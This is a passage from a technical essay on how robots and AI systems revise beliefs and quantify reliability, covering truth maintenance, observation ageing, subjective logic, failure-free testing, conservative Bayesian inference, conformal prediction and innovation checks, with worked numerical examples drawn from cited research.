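Bonanno (2024) argues in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* that revision and update differ less than most logicians think. In his example, an agent believes that the lights in rooms A and B are either both on or both off, and then learns that the light in B is on. If this comes from a camera in B, and nobody has entered either room, the light in A must be on too. But if a robot has just walked into B and set off a motion-activated switch, the agent has learned nothing about A.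 The agent receives the same sentence in both cases, but in Bonanno's model the cases differ in which situations count as closest to those the agent already thought possible. Revision also obeys stronger versions of the conditions that govern update. In practice, a robot that is told only "the light in B is on" can't correctly change its other beliefs unless it also knows how the sender found out and what could have changed since the last observation.

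Where the robot lacks this information, it can calculate how likely each explanation is. In the door example, two independent reports at 10:00 gave a probability of 0.95 that the door was open. If doors change state with probability 0.05 a minute and the robot finds this one shut at 10:10, the probability that it was open at 10:00 is still about 91%, so somebody has most likely closed it. If the robot instead assumes a rate of 0.01, that probability falls to 67%, leaving a one-in-three chance that the camera was wrong. A designer who underestimates how often doors move therefore also makes a good camera look unreliable.

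### Keeping the reasons for a belief

If the camera was wrong, the robot should also doubt everything else it inferred from the ten o'clock sighting, but if somebody closed the door, it can keep most of those conclusions. To withdraw the right ones, the robot needs a record of what supports each conclusion. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with a justification listing the other beliefs that support it. A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief, so the program can keep an assumption until there is evidence against it.

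| No. | Belief | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The camera reported "open" at 10:00 | Observation |
| 2 | The camera works | Assumed in the absence of a fault report |
| 3 | The door was open at 10:00 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Nobody has closed the door since | Assumed in the absence of a report |
| 5 | The door is open now | 3 and 4 |
| 6 | The short route is clear | 5 |

If a technician finds mud on the lens, the robot gives up belief 2 and, with it, beliefs 3, 5 and 6. If a caretaker mentions closing the door at 10:02, the robot gives up beliefs 4, 5 and 6 but keeps 3. Giving up a belief does not mean adopting its opposite. After the technician's report, the robot has no view on whether the door was open, unless it has another justification, such as a colleague who also saw it open.

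When the robot finds the door shut, it can trace belief 5 back to assumptions 2 and 4. The record doesn't show which one is false. To judge that, the robot needs a figure like the 91% calculated above. Justifications also help prevent double counting, because two that trace back to the same camera frame are one piece of evidence.

A truth maintenance system depends on what its programmers chose to record. Belief 4 will stay in place for hours unless somebody gives it an expiry time. The record also stops at the detector, because a neural network doesn't record which training photographs led it to report an open door. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that machines that learn from experience keep comparable records, storing each failure, near miss or recovery with its source, its time, the machine's confidence and the assumptions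 it made. The machine could then recheck, discount or forget an episode when its sensors, the traffic rules or its operating conditions change. The proposal is conceptual, and the difficult part would be recognising which stored assumptions a given change affects.

### Learning how often things change

A robot that stays in service long enough can estimate for itself how often doors move. Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues (2009), in *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation*, developed a method of this kind for software assembled from web services. They model the software as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. Engineers' first estimates of these probabilities are seldom correct, and the true values may change, so they keep the model in use while the software runs and correct it with data from operation. Analysing the corrected model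 can reveal that the software is breaking a requirement, or is about to. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that analysis during operation also has fewer possibilities to examine, because many variables that are still open during development have definite values once a system is running.

The learned probability is a weighted average of the designer's guess and the observed frequency. In the version that Calinescu, Johnson and Rafiq (2011), in *Using Observation Ageing to Improve Markovian Model Learning in QoS Engineering*, start from, the estimate after k observations is

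p<sub>k</sub> = [c / (c + k)] · p<sub>0</sub> + [k / (c + k)] · f<sub>k</sub>

Here p<sub>0</sub> is the designer's guess, f<sub>k</sub> is the share of observations in which the change occurred, and c is the number of observations the guess counts as. Suppose the designer guessed that a door changes state in 1% of minutes, and gave this guess the weight of 100 minutes of observation. If the robot then observes the door for 400 minutes and sees 20 changes, the observed share is 5% and the estimate becomes 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%.

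Counting changes can underestimate or overestimate the true rate. A robot that passes the door only every ten minutes misses changes that cancel out. At a true rate of 5% a minute, it would find the door in a different state on about 33% of its visits, and dividing by ten would give only 3.3% a minute. Sensor errors raise the estimate. If a robot checked the door every minute with the detector from the door example, and each reading erred independently, the readings would change in about 27% of minutes, mostly because of errors. Correcting for both effects requires an estimate of how reliable the detector is.

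The formula also gives an observation from last year as much weight as one from this morning, which is a mistake if the true rate has changed. Calinescu, Johnson and Rafiq therefore weight each observation by α<sup>−age</sup>. With α = 1, all observations count equally. With α = 1.001 and age in seconds, an observation loses half its weight in about 12 minutes. The system can update two running totals instead of storing old observations.

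They tested the method on a simulated workflow from medical research that calls 18 web services and has to succeed at least 95% of the time. With the other services held constant, this required one database service to succeed on at least 99.1% of calls. They simulated about one call a second for 30,000 seconds, during which the service's success rate temporarily fell to 99%. Without ageing, the method was slow to detect the fall, especially if the service had been working well for a long time, and it missed a short fall. With ageing (α = 1.001), it detected the short fall too, and a long period of good service no longer delayed detection.

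However, these results are averages over 100 simulations, and a working system has only one run. A formula in the team's later work implies that a single estimate with this much ageing would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points, more than the difference between 99.1% and 99%. So a single system using the method would often raise a false alarm or miss the fall.

This is the basic trade-off in discounting old evidence. Long memory averages out chance variation but lags behind real changes, while short memory follows real changes quickly and chance variation too. In *Adaptive Model Learning for Continual Verification of Non-Functional Properties* (2014), Calinescu, Rafiq and colleagues let the system set α according to how often observations arrive. If t is the average time between them, the probability that the weighted frequency is wrong by ε or more is at most

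[1 / (4ε²)] · [(α<sup>t</sup> − 1) / (α<sup>t</sup> + 1)]

The designer chooses ε and an upper limit for this probability, and the system calculates α. The team set both values at 0.05 in its tests, so an observation loses half its weight after about 690 newer ones arrive. That takes about 70 seconds at ten observations a second and almost six minutes at two.

The tests used a simulated coin that normally landed heads 96% of the time. This rate temporarily fell to 87%, or to 90% in a shorter case. When observations were frequent, the adaptive method detected the fall as well as a fixed method with short memory, and its estimates fluctuated less. When observations were sparse, it was as accurate and steady as a fixed method with long memory. The short-memory method sometimes came closer to the true value during the fall, but its estimates fluctuated so much that it would probably have caused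 false alarms.

If a robot passes a door every ten minutes, day and night, it needs nearly five days to collect 690 more sightings. The formula is cautious, so a shorter memory would often be enough, but a robot still can't learn quickly about something it seldom sees. The formula also assumes that observations are independent. Failures of a real service tend to come in clusters, and treating each failure in a cluster as separate evidence is another form of double counting.

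If the system learns during operation how often doors change state, the designer doesn't have to state that rate, but still has to assume how quickly it might itself change, by choosing α or the error limits that determine α. This sort of ageing also has no effect once observations stop, because all the old weights shrink in the same proportion and the estimate stays the same however much time passes.

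### Little evidence and balanced evidence

A single probability cannot show how much evidence supports it. Suppose a robot opens automatic doors by radio. One door has opened on one of two attempts, and another on 100 of 200. The robot might estimate a 50% chance of success for both, although it has far more evidence about the second door.

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, keeps the two situations apart. It divides an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are

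b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

To turn an opinion into a single probability, the robot adds part of the uncertainty u to the belief b: P = b + a · u. The base rate a is the probability it would use with no evidence, here 0.5.

| Successes and failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability | Probability after one more success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
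| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.502 |

If the robot only has to decide whether to go to a door once, the 50% estimate is all it needs. The uncertainty in that estimate matters when the robot decides whether another test is worth the time. One more attempt could noticeably change its estimate for the door it has tried twice, but not for the other.

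The robot can also account for the age of its evidence by gradually reducing both counts, which raises uncertainty and moves the probability back towards the base rate. Once the 200 attempts have been reduced to 1% of their original weight, they count as one success and one failure. The probability is still 50%, but it is less certain, so the robot has a reason to test the door again.

Each opinion of this kind is equivalent to a beta distribution, a standard way to describe how likely each possible success rate is. With one success and one failure, the central 95% of that distribution runs from 9% to 91%. With a hundred of each, it runs from 43% to 57%. In either form, the figures measure only the amount of evidence, so if somebody replaces the door's radio receiver, the robot's uncertainty stays at 1% even though the old attempts may no longer be relevant. Two robots that combine their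 counts must also avoid counting the same attempt twice.

### Causes missing from the list

Bayesian updating divides probability among the states that the designers listed. A state with a probability of zero stays at zero, because the correction step multiplies that probability by the likelihood of the evidence. The same step then scales the probabilities of the listed states to add up to 1, even if none of those states fits the evidence well.

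Suppose the building's owner installs a glass door, and the detector reports "open" 95% of the time when it is shut. The robot's list of possibilities contains only an open door and a closed wooden one. After ten independent reports of "open" in quick succession, the robot puts the chance that the way is blocked at one in 3.4 million. Ten copies of one frame produced the same figure, but this time the robot has counted the reports correctly. If the designer had allowed a 1% chance of a closed glass door, the same reports would leave the chance of a blocked way at about one in 30. More reports from that camera would help little, because a report of "open" is slightly more likely with a closed glass door than with an open door. The robot would have to touch the door or use an ultrasonic sensor. Checking for large prediction errors would not help either, since the camera's reports match what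 the robot expects from an open door.

Ma and colleagues argue that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that lies outside the hypotheses a machine represents. In their example, a car is turning left across traffic and a pedestrian may be hidden behind an obstruction. If the car's world model has dropped the hidden area, a later calculation of risk cannot reliably put it back. They do not test this claim, but for a Bayes filter it follows directly from the arithmetic.

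Learning better probabilities does not correct errors in a model's structure. Calinescu and colleagues warned in 2011 that getting the structure wrong "invalidates completely the analysis", though they thought this less likely than wrong probabilities when an experienced person builds the model. In their own workflow, the model gives each of the 18 services its own probability of success. If two services relied on the same server, they could fail together, and the system could learn all 18 probabilities perfectly without detecting the connection.

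Designers can make the list longer. *Taming Model Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems Using Bayesian Model Averaging* (Camilli, Mirandola and Scandurra, 2022) uses several models at once and weights each model's predictions by its probability given the data. In a robotics case study, this improved the system's predictions and plans. But if every model leaves out glass doors, their average does too. A designer could also reserve some probability for "something else", which would stop the robot from becoming certain. The correction step would then need the probability of each reading given "something else", and nobody can estimate that for a cause they haven't thought of.

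Ma and colleagues propose that the machine monitor the assumptions behind its model while it runs. If current evidence does not support them, the car should creep forward for a better view, wait, or abandon the turn. This can protect against a false assumption, such as that all the doors are wooden, if the designers knew they were making it and the machine can check it.

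## How much evidence a statistical guarantee needs

A Bayes filter can calculate correctly from a wrong model, as it did with the glass door. Engineers can instead count errors without modelling their causes. They compare the system's beliefs with the ground truth and work out what error rate the results support. However, the number of comparisons needed soon becomes impractical when the system is allowed to be wrong only rarely.

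### Testing without a failure

Suppose a hospital will accept a delivery robot only if it is wrong about a door less than once in 10,000 sightings. People follow the robot and try every door it reports on. If each sighting has probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of n correct sightings in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The hospital can claim a failure probability below p with 95% confidence once that chance has fallen to 5%, which requires

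n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To support a claim that the error rate is at most one in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 sightings without a mistake, or 300 days of testing at 100 doors a day. If it allows for one mistake, it needs about 47,000 sightings to support the same claim.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability would also depend on what the hospital knew beforehand.

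The formula also assumes independent trials. If the robot looks ten times at each of 3,000 doors, and its ten reports on a door are always right or wrong together, the hospital has only 3,000 independent trials and can claim only an error rate below one in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that the trial right after a failure also fails. Assessors then have to state how confident they are that failures cluster.

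### The limits of testing alone

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate except that it is constant. After t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, this observer should put the probability of another t hours without one at

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To be 95% sure that it will last another 1,000 hours, we would need to have seen it run for 19,000 hours without failing.

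Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By this formula, it would take a billion hours of testing to have even a 50% chance of a billion more without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that this is about 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take more than a century. Bloomfield and Rushby also put the rate of fatal car accidents in the United States at a little over ten per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need almost 300 million miles without a fatal accident.

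In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see a single failure. If a flight system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the wait is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. The wait is shorter for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, it falls to 1.3 years. But testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. A computer can classify thousands of door images in a minute, but somebody still has to establish where each door actually was.

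Testing two detectors separately does not show how often both will be wrong together, because their errors may not be independent. If each is wrong once in 100 sightings and their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same door only once in 10,000, and testing each to one in 100 takes only 300 trials. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately built programs tend to fail together, because an input that defeats one is probably difficult for the other too. Suppose 10% of the doors are difficult, and each detector is wrong about one in ten of these and never about the rest. Each is still wrong once in 100 sightings, but both are wrong once in 1,000, ten times as often as if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli add that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, because they would take as long as testing the whole system.

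Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so those that remain cause failures less often. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. Retraining a neural network raises the same problem, since retraining can change the network's answers on inputs it used to get right.

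### When conditions differ from the test

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability always depends on the environment it operates in, and they knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Test results predict later performance only if the test cases are statistically representative of the cases in operation.

Suppose the hospital's 30,000 sightings were all of wooden doors, and the hospital then replaces one door in 100 with a glass one. If the robot misjudges half the glass doors, its overall failure rate rises to about one in 200, which is fifty times the limit. The earlier sightings did not reveal this risk because they included no glass doors.

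The hospital may not have to repeat the whole test. If the robot sees both kinds of door in proportion to their numbers, and nothing has changed about the wooden ones, 300 correct sightings of glass doors would put an upper limit of one in 100 on the failure rate for glass. Combined with the old record, this puts the limit on the overall rate at about two in 10,000, though with only 90% confidence, because either limit could be wrong. The smaller test is enough only if the testers know what changed and how often the robot will encounter it. If staff have also started propping doors open with trolleys and the testers don't know, the calculation gives false reassurance.

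### Starting with confidence in the design

Authorities can certify airliners because engineers analyse hazards and check the software against its specification as well as testing it. Engineers therefore begin testing with reasons to think that the software has no dangerous faults. They can use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much that prior confidence can reduce the testing needed.

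Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors can rarely justify all of these. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that they can more easily defend a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many probability distributions fit such a statement, and the conservative method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the tests.

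Suppose assessors have confidence θ that a program has no faults at all, and they want 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most b, here one in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies just above b, because a program that narrowly misses the limit is the most likely to pass the tests by luck. After n trials without a failure, the assessors' confidence is then

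θ / [θ + (1 − θ) · (1 − b)<sup>n</sup>]

| Prior confidence that the program has no faults | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,400 |
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

Assessors who start with a prior of 10% need more than the classical method's 30,000 trials, because they are claiming a probability about this particular program. Those who start with a prior of 95% need no trials, so an unjustified prior could replace testing.

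Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb for assessors who are 95% confident that a program has no faults. After the program runs for n hours without a failure, these assessors can expect another 10n hours without one. The probability of this is about 96% in the worst case, compared with 9% for Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no knowledge. Almost all of the 96% comes from the assessors' initial 95% confidence.

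The rule also lets assessors spread testing over time. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the few copies in service during the first year need assurance for only 100,000 hours, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin. Each year's operation then provides evidence for the next. They call this bootstrapping, but it avoids Roxanne's error as long as failures are detected independently of the system's own reports. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar schemes for self-driving vehicles, and methods for carrying confidence across a software change if assessors have reason to think the change was an improvement.

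The prior confidence has to come from evidence other than the tests. A developer's past record is one possible source, but it supports only modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion of a development method and sees it succeed on its first eight products should put the chance of a ninth success at 90%.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence that a program has no faults comes from near-complete understanding of why it works, which engineers can write down and check. Training determines a neural network's behaviour by setting millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can give comparable reasons why those weights are right. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that systems with learned components "may therefore be ineligible" for the method.

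This objection is strongest against claims of perfection. A door detector that has already made mistakes has faults, so its θ is zero, and no number of trials will help. But assessors can instead make a prior claim about the failure rate. If they are 90% confident that it is below one in 100,000, then 8,300 correct trials give them 95% confidence that the rate meets the limit of one in 10,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that this kind of reasoning could reduce road testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible level, provided that confidence in the vehicle is already fairly high. The assessors still need to justify their 90% confidence. For a neural network, much of the available evidence is test results, and using the same results for both the prior and the update would count them twice.

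### Sets of answers with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction suits components that are bound to make some mistakes. Engineers choose an acceptable error rate, and the system gives a set of possible answers large enough to meet it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the common "split" version, which needs labelled cases that the network did not train on.

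Suppose a network assigns probabilities to three positions of a door ("open", "ajar" and "closed"), and engineers want sets of positions that contain the true one 80% of the time.

1. They take nine doors that the network has not seen and record the true position of each.
2. They score each door as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true position. If a door was ajar and the network gave "ajar" 35%, the score is 0.65.
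3. They sort the scores: 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14, 0.21, 0.30, 0.42, 0.65, 0.88.
4. They multiply the number of doors plus one by the chosen rate, 10 × 0.8 = 8, and take the eighth score, 0.65, as the threshold. If the product is not a whole number, they round it up.
5. For a new door, the system lists every position that would score 0.65 or less, which means every position with a probability of at least 35%.

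If the network assigns 93% to "open" for a new door, the set contains only "open". If it assigns 50% to "open", 38% to "ajar" and 12% to "closed", the set contains both "open" and "ajar", which signals the robot to look again.

The method works even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated. It requires only that the nine old doors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten cases is equally likely. The new door's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest eight with probability 80%. Doors drawn at random from one unchanging population are exchangeable, but nine doors from an old building and one from a new wing may not be.

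Guaranteeing a lower error rate requires more cases. With nine cases, engineers can guarantee at most a 90% chance that the prediction set contains the correct answer. A 99.99% guarantee requires at least 9,999 cases. With fewer, the set can meet the guarantee only by including every possible answer.

The guaranteed rate is an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With nine independently chosen doors, the resulting threshold has about a 7% chance of capturing the truth less than 60% of the time. With 1,000 doors, the true rate would nearly always be within three percentage points of the guaranteed 80%.

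The guarantee is also an average over new cases, so it doesn't apply to each case individually. If one door in ten is glass, sets of possible answers that contain the truth for 95% of wooden doors and 45% of glass doors achieve 90% overall. The average can be especially misleading for a robot that acts only when the set contains a single answer. Suppose half its sets contain two answers and always include the truth, while the other half contain one answer and are right 60% of the time. The sets contain the truth 80% of the time, as guaranteed, but the robot is wrong in 40% of the cases in which it acts.

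### Where old cases stop resembling new ones

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set an alarm for a two-armed robot. The developers score normal runs by how unusual they look, and the alarm sounds when a new run scores higher than nearly all of them. If normal runs stay exchangeable, this limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed failures, because the calibration includes no failed runs. The developers also warn that the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment, because hardware wears, sensors drift, and the surroundings and the way people operate the robot change.

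A language model can change while the questions it is asked stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets, varying the numerical precision of the stored model and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Calibrating and testing with the same settings substantially overstated how reliable the prediction sets would be under other settings. An operator who compresses a model to save memory may therefore have to calibrate it again.

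*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out a further problem for software agents. An agent's early decisions change which situations it meets later, so its steps are not exchangeable. One solution is to treat a whole task as a single case, as *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) does for a robot that uses a vision-language model to judge which planned behaviour fits its instructions. This approach needs much more data, since 100 recorded tasks of 20 steps each provide 100 cases rather than 2,000. It also requires new tasks to resemble the recorded ones.

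*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) presents a method for deciding when a small language model running locally should pass a step to a larger one. The method aims only for good calibration on average, which is a weaker property than a conformal guarantee. Its developers say they have not verified the exchangeability across steps that such a guarantee would need.

### Adjusting the sets during operation

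Gibbs and Candès developed adaptive conformal inference for data that may change in any way over time. The system makes its sets larger after each miss and slightly smaller after each success. Let α be the chosen error rate and α<sub>t</sub> the working value that the system uses for prediction t. After the prediction, the system learns the truth and sets err<sub>t</sub> to 1 if the set missed it and to 0 if not. It then updates the working value:

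α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ · (α − err<sub>t</sub>)

Suppose α and the working value α<sub>t</sub> are both 0.1, and the step size γ is 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used. After a miss, the working value falls to 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955, which makes the next set larger. After a success, it rises to 0.1005 instead. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the working value settles only if about one set in ten misses.

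Gibbs and Candès prove that after T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

[max(α<sub>1</sub>, 1 − α<sub>1</sub>) + γ] / (γT)

In the example, the limit is 181/T after T predictions. After 1,000 predictions, it is 18 percentage points, so the sets could have missed the truth 28% of the time. It takes 18,100 predictions to bring the limit down to one point. A step size of 0.05 would reduce that to 1,900 predictions, but the sets would vary much more in size from one prediction to the next.

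The proof makes no assumption about how the data are generated. If the working value falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so the value rises. If it exceeds one, the set is empty and certain to miss, so the value falls. Because the value cannot move far below zero or above one, the miss rate cannot stay above or below the chosen rate indefinitely.

For the same reason, the guarantee alone does not make the sets useful. A system could meet a 90% target without looking at any door, by answering "open, ajar or closed" nine times out of ten and giving an empty set the other time. All the misses could also fall in one week without violating the guarantee. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary conformal one because it covers only the average over the whole sequence.

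The method can still work well in practice. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how sharply share prices would move, with a 90% target. For shares in the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, sets with a fixed α failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive sets stayed close to the target. They highlight four shares because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method performed well on all 12 they examined.

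### When the truth arrives late or not at all

The update requires the correct answer soon after each prediction. A system that predicts share prices gets that answer every day, but a robot that reports a door as closed and takes another route may never learn whether it was right.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) studied predictions whose outcomes arrive τ steps later. Their rule uses the result of prediction t to set the working value for prediction t + τ. With a delay of five steps, the first prediction affects the sixth, the eleventh and so on, so the system in effect runs five separate sequences, each updated a fifth as often. With the same starting value and step size as before, their limit on the distance from the target after T predictions is 181τ/T. A delay of 30 steps raises the number of predictions needed to come within one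 point of the target from 18,100 to 543,000.

Much of that increase comes from keeping the sequences separate. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) also gives a limit for a rule with one shared threshold that changes whenever an answer arrives. Under this rule, the longest delay adds to the number of predictions required instead of multiplying it. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.005, a delay of up to 30 steps raises the requirement only from about 20,100 predictions to 23,100. All these figures are worst cases, and typical performance may be much better.

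Neither rule can make old information current. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the system's "memory", the time it takes for the correlation between earlier and later errors to fall to 37%. In one of their simulations, this takes about 20 steps. The correlation is 77% after a delay of five steps but 13% after 40, when the feedback provides little information about current errors. The ratio of delay to memory explained performance well when errors drifted gradually, but less well when their size varied in bursts or the process switched between regimes.

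When a system learns the truth about only some of its predictions, the method in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) gives those cases more weight. If the system has a 10% chance of learning the truth about a prediction, it adjusts its uncertainty intervals ten times as much when it does. In a test on share prices with 10% of the true values visible, the intervals' coverage stayed close to the 90% target, but a large step size made them much wider. In another test, a person taught a robot arm to wipe a line off a surface, then switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. The arm's uncertainty rose, and it asked for help more often than one using an earlier method. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns the long run, while real robot deployments last a limited time.

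The weighting requires a known, nonzero probability that the system would receive each answer. A robot that never tries the doors it has inferred are closed gets no evidence about whether those inferences are correct, however it weights its other answers. It would have to try some of those doors at random, or have a person do so.

Following up predictions also takes resources. Wang and Simeone consider a system that can wait for the outcomes of only a few predictions at a time. In one test, a program gave a set of answers to each of 3,610 questions, and the correct answers arrived 30 questions later on average. The error was how far the best answer in each set fell short of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a target of 0.3. A simple policy of following only the latest questions received almost no feedback when it had room for four, and its error stayed close to 1. It needed room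 for 16 to approach the target. Wang and Simeone's method selects questions at random, waits longer for their answers and weights the results. Its error came closer to the target as capacity grew, and with room for 32 its sets were almost as small as if it had followed every question.

They also tested the method on medical images, where the program had to mark tumours and miss no more than 10% of their area on average. With room for eight images, it stayed close to this target for average delays from 8 to 128 images, although longer delays made it mark larger areas. The delays in both tests were simulated, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs.

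Some robots cannot directly measure the quantity they predict. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, consider a drone that learns how its motion changes but cannot directly measure the rates of change. Their method instead scores the combined effect of disturbances and learning errors accumulated over a period. They have demonstrated it only in simulation.

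A software agent can sometimes check a step immediately, for example by reading back a file it has just saved. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that whether a step was correct may depend on the outcome of the whole task. The agent may then have to finish the task before it can learn from its first step.

Late feedback can also be wrong. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) shows that errors in the feedback can severely weaken the guarantee, and proposes ways to filter or compensate for them. For example, if an agent's own check detects only half of its misses, the update will bring the reported miss rate to the 10% target while the true miss rate is 20%.

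### What each guarantee promises

| Method | Promise | Cases it covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free testing | If the failure rate were above the limit, so clean a record would occur at most 5% of the time | Operation under the tested conditions | Independent, representative trials, and testers notice every failure |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | At least a stated probability that the failure rate is below the limit | Operation under the tested conditions | The same, plus justified prior confidence |
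| Conformal prediction | The set contains the truth at the chosen rate | An average over new cases and possible calibration sets | Old and new cases are exchangeable |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The share of misses approaches the chosen rate | The whole sequence of predictions | The system learns the truth promptly and correctly |

Which guarantee is available depends largely on whether the system gets prompt feedback on its beliefs. A robot that tries most of the doors it reports on can use the adaptive method, which does not assume that the building stays the same. If nobody will learn for months whether a belief was true, engineers have to rely on earlier tests and find other evidence that conditions have not changed since.

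## Checks a running system can make on its own beliefs

A robot that will not learn for months whether a belief was true can still look for signs of error while it works. It can compare the belief with its own predictions, another source, its training data, or a new observation of what the belief describes. A comparison can reveal an error only if the error affects the two sides differently, which is why Roxanne could learn nothing by comparing her fuel gauge with itself.

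### Measuring a surprise

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall. From its last position and speed it predicts that its distance sensor will read 20 m, but the sensor reads 23 m. Engineers who work on tracking call this prediction error the innovation. To judge whether 3 m is a lot, the robot squares the error and divides it by the variance it expected, S, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the noise of the sensor:

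q = (measured − predicted)² / S

If S is 1 m², q is 9. When the robot's model is right and errors follow a bell curve, q has a chi-square distribution and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 9 is good evidence that something is wrong.

With a threshold of 3.84, one sound reading in 20 sets off a false alarm, or one every two seconds at ten readings a second. Raising the threshold to 10.83 cuts false alarms to one in 1,000 sound readings, but the check then misses the 3 m error. The robot can do better by adding up q over several readings. If the sensor develops a constant error of 1.5 m that the prediction does not share, a single reading exceeds 3.84 only about a third of the time. The sum over ten readings exceeds 18.3, the threshold with the same 5% false alarm rate, about 93% of the time, provided the noise in each reading is independent.

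These figures depend on S. A robot that expected a variance of 4 m² would calculate q as 2.25 and accept the reading. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of how autonomous systems can show users when to trust them, notes that the test needs a precise model and may not show why a reading fails. The sensor may be faulty, the robot's wheels may have slipped, or somebody may have moved the wall if it is an office partition.

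A more serious weakness appears when the prediction and the measurement share an error. Suppose the wall is 20 m away, but the sensor always reads 3 m too far and the robot used the same sensor to build its map. The robot predicts 23 m, measures 23 m, and calculates q as zero.

A sensor that starts out accurate can gradually lead to the same situation. Suppose its error grows by 0.1 m with each reading, and the robot corrects its estimate by a fifth of each prediction error. The average prediction error settles at 0.5 m, so the alarm sounds on about 8% of readings instead of 5%, which is easy to miss. After 30 readings, the sensor is off by 3 m and the robot's estimate by about 2.6 m.

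### Maps that become too certain

Robots that map an unfamiliar building infer the positions of landmarks from their own position, and their own position from the landmarks. Researchers call this task simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. A mapping program is consistent if its errors are about as large as its stated uncertainty implies. Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis explain that when a program is inconsistent, nobody knows how accurate its estimates are.

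Researchers can measure consistency in simulation, where they know the true position of everything. They run the program many times and divide each squared error by the variance the program reported. For a single quantity, such as the robot's heading, the average should be close to 1. A much higher average means the program is overconfident.

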